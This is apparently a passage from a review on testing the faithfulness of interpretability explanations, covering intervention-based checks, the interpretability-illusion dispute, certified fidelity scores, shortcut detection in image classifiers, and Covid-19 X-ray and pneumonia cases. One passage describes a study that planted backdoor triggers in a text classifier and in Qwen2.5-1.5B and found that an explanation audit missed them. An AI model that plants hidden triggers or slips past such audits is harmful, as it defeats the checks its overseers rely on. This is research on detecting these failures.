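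Removing the part of the MLP direction that shouldn't matter eliminates most of the direction's effect, and swapping the entire layer has no useful effect. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. It is also close to a direction that the researchers derived separately from what the name-copying heads respond to (cosine similarity 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions).

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They point out that inputs naturally vary along ineffective directions too, so a genuine direction will usually have an ineffective part. When they apply the removal check to the toy network's third unit, which does carry the signal, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject that unit.

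That figure depends on leaving the trimmed direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a swap requires, makes the output 5. But the illusory direction then also gives 5, because only one combination of hidden units can affect the toy network's single output. So the toy network can't show whether the check works. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, so the two directions can give different results there.

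Wu and colleagues also object that a direction that changes only 4% of answers doesn't count as a finding. They repeated the experiment and got almost the same numbers, 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They also show that a reduced preference can mean very little. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference halves but no answer changes. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often split a job among several components, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. The preference in GPT-2 was also much larger than in Wu and colleagues' example. It averaged about 33 to 1, and cutting the log odds by 46.7% from that average leaves about 6 to 1.

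This dispute matters less in practice than its tone suggests, because both groups would advise against reporting that the MLP layer stores the order of the names. The first group objects that the effect runs through a dormant pathway, and the second that it is too small.

The two groups disagree more about factual recall. In a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues found directions that could make the model complete a sentence about one landmark with another landmark's city. These directions also failed the removal check. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts, so it may do no more than reproduce the donor's answer. They want researchers to fit directions on many examples and test them on different ones. Their objection is fair for the landmarks, but not for the sentences about Mary and John.

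### Mappings flexible enough to fit almost anything

A rotation is a fairly rigid way to line up a model with an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible mapping at all. They proved that under five assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, provided the swaps use values that real inputs can produce. The assumptions are:

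- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The direct model from the pairs task shows how such a mapping can produce spurious agreement. The model scored 50% because nothing in it uses $D_1$. But we can also describe its two units as $D_1$ and $E$, where $E$ is 1 if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise. This loses no information, since $D_1$ and $E$ together determine $D_2$. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, so $E$ is 0. If we replace $D_1$ with the donor's value of 0 and leave $E$ unchanged, $D_2$ must become 1 to differ from the new $D_1$. The model then answers "yes", as the algorithm predicted.

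With this description, the direct model scores 100% on all 256 swaps, even though the model hasn't changed. The translation back into $D_1$ and $D_2$ now performs the comparison that the model was supposed to perform. In a large network, a flexible mapping can do far more, because activations that differ for every input identify the input, and a powerful mapping can compute the rest.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. They tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on the same kind of sentence about two people. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet flexible mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, since they can't do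 the task.

The researchers measured accuracy on a held-out set of the same kind, so the mappings didn't simply memorize the sentences used to fit them. An ordinary split between training and test data therefore doesn't catch mappings that score well regardless of what the model learned, but comparing the model with its untrained version does. For the largest model, the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, so its score isn't evidence of what the model learned. Rotations and similar linear mappings came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, and their score rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

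Networks don't have to store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, although they know of no demonstration that a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable like that. Researchers who use only linear mappings may therefore miss a real mechanism, but if they allow any mapping, they may find one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to choose between these risks.

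Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and they hold that a network implements any algorithm that some mapping recovers, in the minimal sense that a researcher can use the mapping to control the network. But they deny that every such implementation is an explanation. People want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do on cases they haven't seen, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to do that. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the two-step algorithm, we expect the child to handle pairs of arrows too. A mapping justifies the same expectation about a network only if it still works on new kinds of input.

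The contrived mappings can be hard to find. One of Sutter and colleagues' algorithms stayed at about 50% under every mapping they tried, and they attribute this to the mappings still not being powerful enough. This difficulty makes accidental success less likely for some algorithms, but the results on untrained language models show that it happens too often to ignore.

Geiger and colleagues' reply seems right, but it is a large concession. If only performance on new kinds of input distinguishes an explanation from a contrivance, then interchange intervention accuracy on the original kind of input cannot by itself establish that an explanation is faithful in any useful sense.

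### Features that depend on the data used to find them

Even a simple mapping, chosen in good faith, can describe a feature that exists only in the researcher's data. Suppose a researcher studies the direct model using only the eight inputs whose second pair matches. On those inputs, the final answer is "yes" exactly when the first pair matches. The researcher concludes that $D_2$ stores whether the first pair matches, tests this with all 64 swaps among those inputs, and gets 100%. On the full set of 256 swaps, the same claim scores 50%, because it fails whenever the donor and the original differ in whether their second pair matches.

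There are many more ways to make this mistake with language models. A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the texts that activate it most strongly. Makelov and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and others in which this method led to conflicting interpretations of the same neurons on different datasets. Even a consistent interpretation may describe something that the model doesn't use. Wu and colleagues cite a test of neuron descriptions written by GPT-4, in which the activations of some neurons closely followed a concept but had little or no effect on the model's answers about it.

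The usual response is to fit on more varied data. Makelov and colleagues found that distributed alignment search overfitted when they trained it on sentences with only a few names. More variety helps, but the researcher still chooses what to vary. Fitting on a hundred names in one sentence pattern doesn't show whether the explanation holds for other patterns.

### What a faithfulness score averages over

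The direct model's $D_2$ scored 100% or 50% depending on which inputs the researcher used, and neither number is a mistake. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this dependence explicit by writing any such score as an average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\big[\,Y(X, I)\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs and $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions. $Y$ is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1, such as whether the model's answer matched the algorithm's. Like an average temperature given without a place and a season, a score given without $\mathcal{D}$ and $\Pi$ is incomplete.

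Asiaee tested a reduced network as an explanation of a network that reads handwritten digits. The reduced network kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. For each test, Asiaee replaced the values of some of those units with their values from another image and checked whether the full and reduced networks still agreed. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. One could prefer the lower figure because the test is harder, or the higher one because heavy swapping creates activations that no real image would produce. Either way, reporting "99% fidelity" without mentioning the 10% chance of swapping would mislead readers.

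Asiaee's main contribution is a certificate, a lower limit on the average score that holds with a stated confidence, usually 95%. Researchers often watch results come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee's intervals stay valid however often researchers check them and whenever they stop. After 2,000 tests, a standard version of these intervals extends about 0.07 on either side, while a version that takes advantage of consistent results extends about 0.005.

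On GPT-2 Small, Asiaee tested groups of attention heads that researchers had identified as responsible for the task with two names. Asiaee scored each group by patching recovery, which is the share of performance lost on a corrupted prompt that comes back when the group's heads are restored to their values from the clean prompt. If the model's preference for the right name is 3 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 2.4 after the heads are restored, recovery is 0.8. Five groups of between 3 and 13 heads had average recoveries of 0.959 to 0.972. Certifying an average recovery of at least 0.95 took 357 tests for the 13-head group and 840 for the 3-head group.

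These results strongly support the narrow claim that restoring these heads brings back nearly all of the preference, on average, for prompts of this kind. Asiaee didn't measure interchange intervention accuracy on GPT-2, so the certificates don't show that the heads follow any particular algorithm. An average of 0.97 is also compatible with complete failure on 3% of prompts, which could all be of one type that matters to somebody. Unlike a mathematical proof about a model's accuracy, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong even about the average.

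Someone who tries 100 groups of heads and reports the best will tend to report one that scored well partly by chance. Asiaee's simplest remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error for each group by 100, so that the whole search has at most a 5% chance of a false certificate.

No amount of sampling would have exposed the problem with the flexible mappings. They score 100% on untrained models, so more tests would only narrow the interval around 100%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method reliably estimates a chosen score but can't show that the score measures the right thing.

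### Certifying explanations alongside predictions

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) proposes making explanations part of a model's approval. It begins with a theorem about two models that make identical predictions on the certification data, and therefore have identical accuracy, calibration and every other score computed from those predictions. One of the models gives heavy weight to a feature that is always zero in those data, such as a word that never occurs in them. When the feature appears after deployment, the models' predictions diverge. In a demonstration, one model's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41.

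The theorem is correct, but it covers only checks computed from predictions on the certification data. A tester who thought to include the missing word could catch the bad model without looking inside it. However, nobody can include every word, and in a simple linear model the suspicious word is visible in the weights.

Shakhovska and colleagues therefore propose a joint certificate. It requires the model's predictions to be reliable enough and its explanations to be both faithful enough and stable, meaning that they don't change much under small changes in the inputs or conditions. Most of their experiments test the explanations only for stability. They record how much weight the model gives to each feature overall, then measure how far this profile has drifted from a reference. This is reasonable for their linear models, whose explanations are exact by construction. In general, though,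 stable explanations aren't necessarily faithful, because a method could give the same wrong explanation every time.

The proposal is most interesting when someone has tampered with the model. The researchers planted a rare cue in a text classifier's training messages so that an attacker could later control the result for any message by adding the cue. Attack success rose from 28% to 88%, and accuracy improved from 0.73 to 0.89 because the cue made the poisoned task easier. Drift in the explanation profile rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack got stronger, which was a warning sign that accuracy didn't provide. But the limit in their other experiments is 0.20, so a model with a drift of 0.18 would have passed.

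Shakhovska and colleagues also planted a trigger phrase in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. When a fifth of one class's training examples contained the trigger, the attack worked 99% of the time. The prediction certificate on clean data barely changed. The explanation audit also missed the trigger, because it measured how much each word contributed to the model's output in a set of clean texts, and none of them contained the phrase. They report this as a limit of the method. It is a serious limit because people most want to find hidden triggers in language models, and the audit depends on its choice of inputs just as a test of predictions does.

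### Checks to run before calling an explanation faithful

None of these checks takes much effort compared with finding the explanation. To run them, the researcher needs a proposed mechanism and a way to intervene on the model.

1. Write down the inputs, the interventions and the score before running the test. Include the donor inputs, because a narrow choice of donors can hide a failure as easily as a narrow choice of originals.
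2. Work out what a component with no role would score. If half of the swaps shouldn't change the answer, report the other half separately.
3. Run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If it does about as well there, the mapping is doing the work. A deliberately wrong algorithm makes a useful second control.
4. For a direction found by optimization, swap the whole component too, and swap the direction without the part that can't affect later layers. If the effect vanishes in both cases, suspect a dormant pathway. Then look for the earlier components that write to the direction and the later ones that read it.
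5. Fit on one kind of input and test on another, changing the sentence pattern or the source of the images as well as the names. Keep the mapping fixed while doing so.
6. Break the average down by type of input and report the worst type with its sample size. A group with 12 examples and no failures could still have a failure rate above 20%.
7. Give an interval that allows for early stopping, and say how many components, directions or algorithms the search tried before it found this one.

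When an explanation passes, the claim made for it should go no further than the tests support. For the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small, the claim might be that in sentences that introduce two people and repeat one name, swapping this direction after layer 8 changes the model's answer to the other name about 75% of the time, including with names and templates not used to find the direction.

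## Searching for a shortcut that nobody has named

Interventions test a mechanism that somebody has already proposed. For example, an engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on the hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray can erase the tag and see whether the output changes. Without a specific suspicion, she doesn't know what to edit, so she has to look through explanations for something odd. She can find a shortcut this way only if it appears in the images she looks at, the explanation method shows it, and she recognizes it as a problem.

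### The horse classifier

This kind of search has sometimes worked well. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

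The researchers then made relevance maps by passing the classifier's score for "horse" backward through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. Every pixel ends up with a number, and the numbers add up to the score. The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

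Once the team had seen the tag, they needed only a few edits to confirm the shortcut. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph stopped the Fisher vector classifier from detecting a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the classifier detect one. Cutting out the tag barely changed the deep network's output.

Nobody can read thousands of maps carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program, SpRAy, that sorts them into groups. It shrinks each map to a 20-by-20 grid and links it to the maps most like it. A matrix $W$ records the links, a diagonal matrix $D$ records how many links each map has, and the program computes the eigenvalues of

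$$L = D - W.$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, four maps that form two linked pairs give 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups usually overlap a little. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

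SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse photographs: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, the tag in landscape photographs, and the tag in portrait ones. The same analysis of the photographs found only one group, because the tag covers so few pixels.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by hand. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

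The method was well suited to finding both shortcuts. Each appeared in the same part of the frame in many images, so the maps for predictions that relied on it looked alike, and anyone who looked there could see it. We can't tell from these successes how many other shortcuts the same search missed.

### Planting artifacts to measure the search

To find out how often a search fails, researchers need models with known shortcuts. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For some classifiers, they first added an artifact to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

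They then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. They took images that a classifier had assigned to other classes, added the artifact, and counted how often the answer switched to the marked class. A classifier counted as flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artifact.

The researchers first tested feature attribution, a family of explanations that produces heat maps. The table gives results on hand X-rays for two of the four methods. The gradient method measures how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, and guided backpropagation is a variant that passes only positive signals backward. The scores measure how similar two images look. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high.

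| What the researchers compared | Better if | Gradient, tag | Guided, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal measure: flawed model's map of a marked image, and the artifact alone | High | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause-for-concern measure: flawed and normal models' maps of an unmarked image | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False-alarm measure: flawed and normal models' maps of a marked image | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

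The first row shows that the maps point to a tag fairly well if the engineer has a tagged image to examine. But they fail on the blur, since she could suspect it, choose a blurred image, and still get a map that didn't highlight the background.

The second row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the artifact and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that she would not discover the tag from the maps. The 0.75 for guided backpropagation supports this, since the flawed model's maps look much like a normal model's. The 0.37 for the gradient method is harder to interpret, because by their rule of thumb the two models' maps look quite different. But an engineer usually has no normal model to compare hers with, and the score doesn't show how much the maps of two normal models would differ.

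The false alarms are just as troubling. The researchers compared normal models' maps of tagged images with the tag alone. On hand X-rays, the gradient method scored 0.56 for normal models, not far below the 0.65 for models that relied on the tag. On dog photographs, it scored 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for flawed ones, so the maps matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored it.

The second family, concept activation, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the flawed and normal models did not differ significantly, so a report limited to anatomy would not have exposed the flaws. This method was less prone to false alarms.

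Adebayo and colleagues also tried a version that finds concepts by cutting images into segments, so the user would not have to name the shortcut. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The third family, training-point ranking, estimates which training images most influenced the model's result for a given test image. When the test image contained the artifact, more of the top-ranked training images for a flawed model contained it too. This held even for the blur, and is the most encouraging result for that artifact. But somebody still has to pick a blurred test image and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. One standard check on these rankings, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class, improved for flawed models.

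The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible artifacts. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
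| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heat maps and concept tests made people more hesitant about the flawed model, but the resulting neutral ratings would be unlikely to stop a deployment. Only participants who had both a warning and concept tests rejected the flawed model.

### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favorable conclusion by replacing the human reader with a program. For each artifact, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models to recognize simple computer-generated shapes. They then used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a second classifier to tell whether the model behind an explanation was flawed. The score is this classifier's accuracy on the remaining 30 models of each kind,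 with new images; guessing would give 50%.

The artifacts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. The ranges in the table cover all three.

| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the 3D shapes, heat maps revealed which models were flawed at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no artifact and belonged to a class the researchers had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious signal in those maps.

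This result is compatible with the failures that Adebayo and colleagues found. They asked whether explanations look different and whether people act on them, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether explanations contain any information that separates the two groups of models. Cardozo and colleagues' second classifier had also learned from 70 models with the same artifact it had to detect. The artifact was unknown only in the sense that nobody told the program where to look, since an engineer who could assemble such a training set would already have named the shortcut.

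Cardozo and colleagues also make a good criticism of the similarity measures. Heat maps made of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 for ideal maps. Under their own method, the noise scored 51% and the ideal maps 82%. Interpreting a similarity score therefore requires comparing it with the score of a worthless explanation.

### Searches that return words

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 describe a suspected shortcut in words, so that a person doesn't have to spot it in a map. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that rank images by how well they match a text. A captioning model describes every image, a language model extracts the things mentioned, and the program searches for things that are more or less common among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection. For example, when one model ranked faces for the word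 "good", smiling faces were overrepresented among the top results.

The captioning model makes mistakes, but Parent and colleagues show that these needn't reverse a finding. Suppose it mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. If these rates are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest, then on average

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}},$$

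where $\Delta$ is the feature's frequency among the top-ranked images minus its frequency overall. If hats appear in 40% of the top images and 10% of all images, the true difference is 30 points. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the program would see a difference of 16.5 points, which is smaller but in the right direction. The same formula shows what the method will miss. If captions never mention a faint blur, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both zero, and so is the observed difference, however heavily the model relies on the blur.

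Of 15 associations found in one collection of faces, 14 pointed in the same direction in another. The extracted features also predicted which images would rank in the top 5%, with an average area under the curve of 0.93. That is a good result, but the detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many associations the models really had. In a test on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs types of bird with matching backgrounds, the program extracted words such as "ocean" and "trees". This shows that the captions mentioned the backgrounds, but not that a model relied on them.

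*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring detection. Its agent, built on a language model, guesses what a vision model relies on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and revises it if the results disagree. The researchers evaluated the agent on 130 models with planted reliances of 18 types. Its descriptions predicted the models' behavior better than those of simpler methods, but less well when the reliance was weak or counterintuitive, as with an apron detector that responds only when a man wears the apron. The researchers suggest that the agent's own expectations limit what it tests, which is a serious weakness in a search for shortcuts that nobody expects.

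Another ten models were each built to rely on two attributes. Five gave a high score only when both attributes were present, and the agent found both attributes in 80% of these models. The other five gave a high score when either attribute was present, and the agent found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. These rates are very rough because each group had only five models. One success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

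Other researchers search inside the model using learned features, directions in its activations that each tend to stand for one recognizable thing. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that small circuits of such features revealed the shortcut in all seven image classes examined. But the researchers were using a new method to confirm shortcuts that earlier work had reported, and for each class they chose an image that contained the shortcut.

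Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, automate the choice. Their program flags a feature if it has a strong connection to a class inside the model but is rarely active on pictures of that class. It flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which matches earlier findings, but two matching examples don't give a detection rate either. The rule also counts a feature as "causal" if it has a strong connection and is often active, so it could miss a classifier that recognizes cows by their pastures.

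### What an empty search is worth

When a search turns up a possible shortcut, an engineer can usually test it by removing the feature from images that have it and adding it to images that don't, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. She should also make a control edit, such as pasting in a blank patch of the same size, in case the model reacts to any alteration. Where edits are quick, even a search method with many false alarms is useful, because each alarm takes only a few minutes to check. She should keep searching after finding one shortcut, since the horse classifier relied on hurdles as well as tags.

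If the search finds no shortcut, researchers have nothing to edit. That result is evidence against a particular kind of shortcut only to the extent that the method has detected that kind in tests. Ordinary-looking heat maps are almost no evidence against reliance on a blurred background, because the maps failed to show the blur even when researchers knew it was there. The same maps are better evidence against reliance on a tag, if some of the examined images contain one.

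A team can measure the detection rate by planting shortcuts of the relevant kind and strength in copies of the model, mixing in clean copies, and giving them all to searchers who don't know which are which. The searchers need to know only as much as the people who will do the real search, since a warning alone moved the median rating in one of Adebayo and colleagues' groups from 3 to 2. To work out the chance that a model is clean from the detection rate, the team also needs to estimate how common such shortcuts are.

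Researchers can't plant a kind of shortcut they haven't thought of, so these measurements will always leave some kinds uncovered. Tests on data from other sources, like the tests of the Covid-19 networks, partly cover these, because a model can fail them even if nobody has named its shortcut.

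## Judging whether the mechanism is acceptable

Once engineers know what a model relies on, someone has to decide whether it should. This was easy for the source tag on the horse photographs, which is obviously not a feature of horses. Some cases in medicine are harder, because a feature can predict a disease at every hospital where researchers can test it but have nothing to do with the disease, or be safe for one use and dangerous for another.

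### Networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Hospitals short of laboratory tests might have used them to help manage patients. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) pointed out that many of these groups had taken their positive X-rays from one source and their negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, medical or not, would then predict the diagnosis perfectly.

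They built two datasets and trained networks on each. The first, Dataset I, followed the usual design. Its positive films came from an online collection of 408 images, many of them cut from figures in scientific papers, and its 112,120 negative films came from one American hospital. Both kinds of film in Dataset II came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positives from a group of hospitals and 96,270 negatives from a single hospital over a different period. They expected this more uniform dataset to contain fewer shortcuts.

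DeGrave and colleagues then tested each network on held-back films from its own dataset and on films from the other dataset, which stood in for a new hospital. Area under the curve fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. They describe this as a loss of half the model's performance, which fits if performance is measured from 0.5, the score for guessing, since the networks then lost 47% and 60% of their advantage. Using the more uniform Spanish data did not prevent the drop.

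Even a fall of this size could have had a cause other than shortcuts. "Positive" might have meant different things in the two datasets, since journals tend to print films with visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients with clear lungs. So the researchers relabeled the Spanish films, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19. They also tried simpler models. The fall persisted in both cases, so neither the difference in labels nor excess complexity was the cause.

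Heat maps gave more direct evidence. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side, arrows on films from journals, the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

The researchers also trained a separate network to redraw negative films as positive ones, and vice versa. When it turned a negative film into a positive one, it made the lungs cloudier, which matches how radiologists recognize the disease. But it also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness at the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn films to their new class, so the redrawing had altered most of what they relied on. Because it altered all these features at once, nobody could tell from this how much the markers mattered.

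The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative film. With the positive film's marker, the negative film's chance of showing Covid-19, as estimated by the network, rose from about one in a million to about 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect. The positive film's odds fell by a factor of about 280 when it received the other marker, more than with any random patch. The network still put its chance of Covid-19 near 99%, so the marker was not the only cue. Moving the shoulders in a negative film up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive films, also raised the odds more than 600-fold.

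### Shortcuts that survive a test at another hospital

An external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital, and the patient's sex could be one. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to identify sex and the projection, meaning whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. These networks worked well on both datasets, with an area under the curve of at least 0.949. If men are more likely than women to have Covid-19 in both places, a classifier could pass the external test partly by recognizing men. An explanation can reveal this when the test doesn't, so DeGrave and colleagues want explanations before any hospital uses such a model.

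The evidence on this point is suggestive but incomplete. A shortcut keeps working at a new hospital only if networks can still detect it there and it still correlates with the disease. The experiment tested only whether networks could detect sex and projection. For projection, the correlation with the disease reversed. In the Spanish data, 58% of films from the positive source were front-to-back, against 5% from the negative source. In Dataset I, the shares were 26% for the positive source and 40% for the negative. A network that had learned from the Spanish data to treat front-to-back films as positive would have done worse on Dataset I as a result.

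Patient position is a better example. Editing the shoulders showed that the network used it, and patients were positioned differently in positive and negative films in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, although they didn't measure that share.

### Shortcuts that cover the whole image

Some shortcuts affect every pixel of an X-ray, so engineers can't crop them out as they can a side marker. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, cite work in which networks were given only the lungs and still got nearly perfect scores that did not carry over to other hospitals. They suspected contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the software that processes the image. A heat map can't confirm or rule out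 this suspicion, because it would highlight the lungs whether the network was responding to a shadow there or to the sharpness of the ribs.

The researchers randomly split 46,894 normal films into two halves, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. None of the patients had a recorded finding, so the networks could succeed only by detecting the change. The researchers then checked these detectors on films from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group that had collected its positive and negative films at the same hospitals in the same months. The detectors scored close to 0.5 on these films, as they should have. When the researchers changed the positive films, the detectors separated the two classes perfectly.

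On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, the sharpness detector scored 0.84 and the contrast detector 0.81. Networks that had never been trained on a case of Covid-19 could therefore distinguish Covid-19 images from the others in that dataset fairly well. Zhang and colleagues also trained one Covid-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford films. The table shows the area under the curve for each.

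| Training data | Test films from the same source | Wisconsin | Spain | Several institutions (MIDRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The classifier with the perfect score was close to useless elsewhere, while the mediocre one kept its score. The two datasets differ in other ways, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole difference. But the detectors found little sign of either shortcut in the three outside datasets. One of these came from Spain, like DeGrave and colleagues' second dataset, but its positive and negative films came from the same 11 hospitals over the same three months. This supports DeGrave and Janizek's advice, in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative films.

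### A true pattern that would have endangered patients

With Covid-19, the hard part was discovering what the networks used. Once that was known, judging it was easy, because no doctor would defend a diagnosis based on the sharpness of the film. In a well-known study of pneumonia, anyone could see what the model used, but whether that was acceptable depended on what the hospital meant to do with the model.

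*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a rule-learning program produced a readable rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

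The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that took the rule to mean that asthmatics were safe at home would have withheld the care that lowered their death rate.

The records support an estimate of one quantity, and the hospital needs another:

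$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}).$$

Suppose 5% of asthmatics die under the usual care and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is right about next year's asthmatics as long as hospitals keep treating them the same way. If a hospital starts sending home everybody with a predicted risk below 8%, the asthmatics go home and a quarter of them die. The prediction fails because the hospital acted on it. Testing the model on held-back records can't reveal this problem in advance, since those patients received the usual care too. The model even scores better on those records for having learned the pattern.

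The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same rule from the same data. They knew several ways to correct that rule, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received faster care, for example, the networks might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read.

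Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a model that adds up a separate score for each feature and for some pairs of features:

$$\text{log odds of death} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each $f$ is a graph that a doctor can look at, and together the graphs are the model, so the explanation is faithful by construction. The model's area under the curve was 0.857, slightly better than that of the four other methods compared. It again learned the asthma pattern, and it also learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the same cause, since these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care.

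This model is acceptable if the user only wants to forecast deaths under existing care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says it is a good model for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The weights, the explanation and the accuracy on the records are the same for both uses.

### A strange method that gives the right answers

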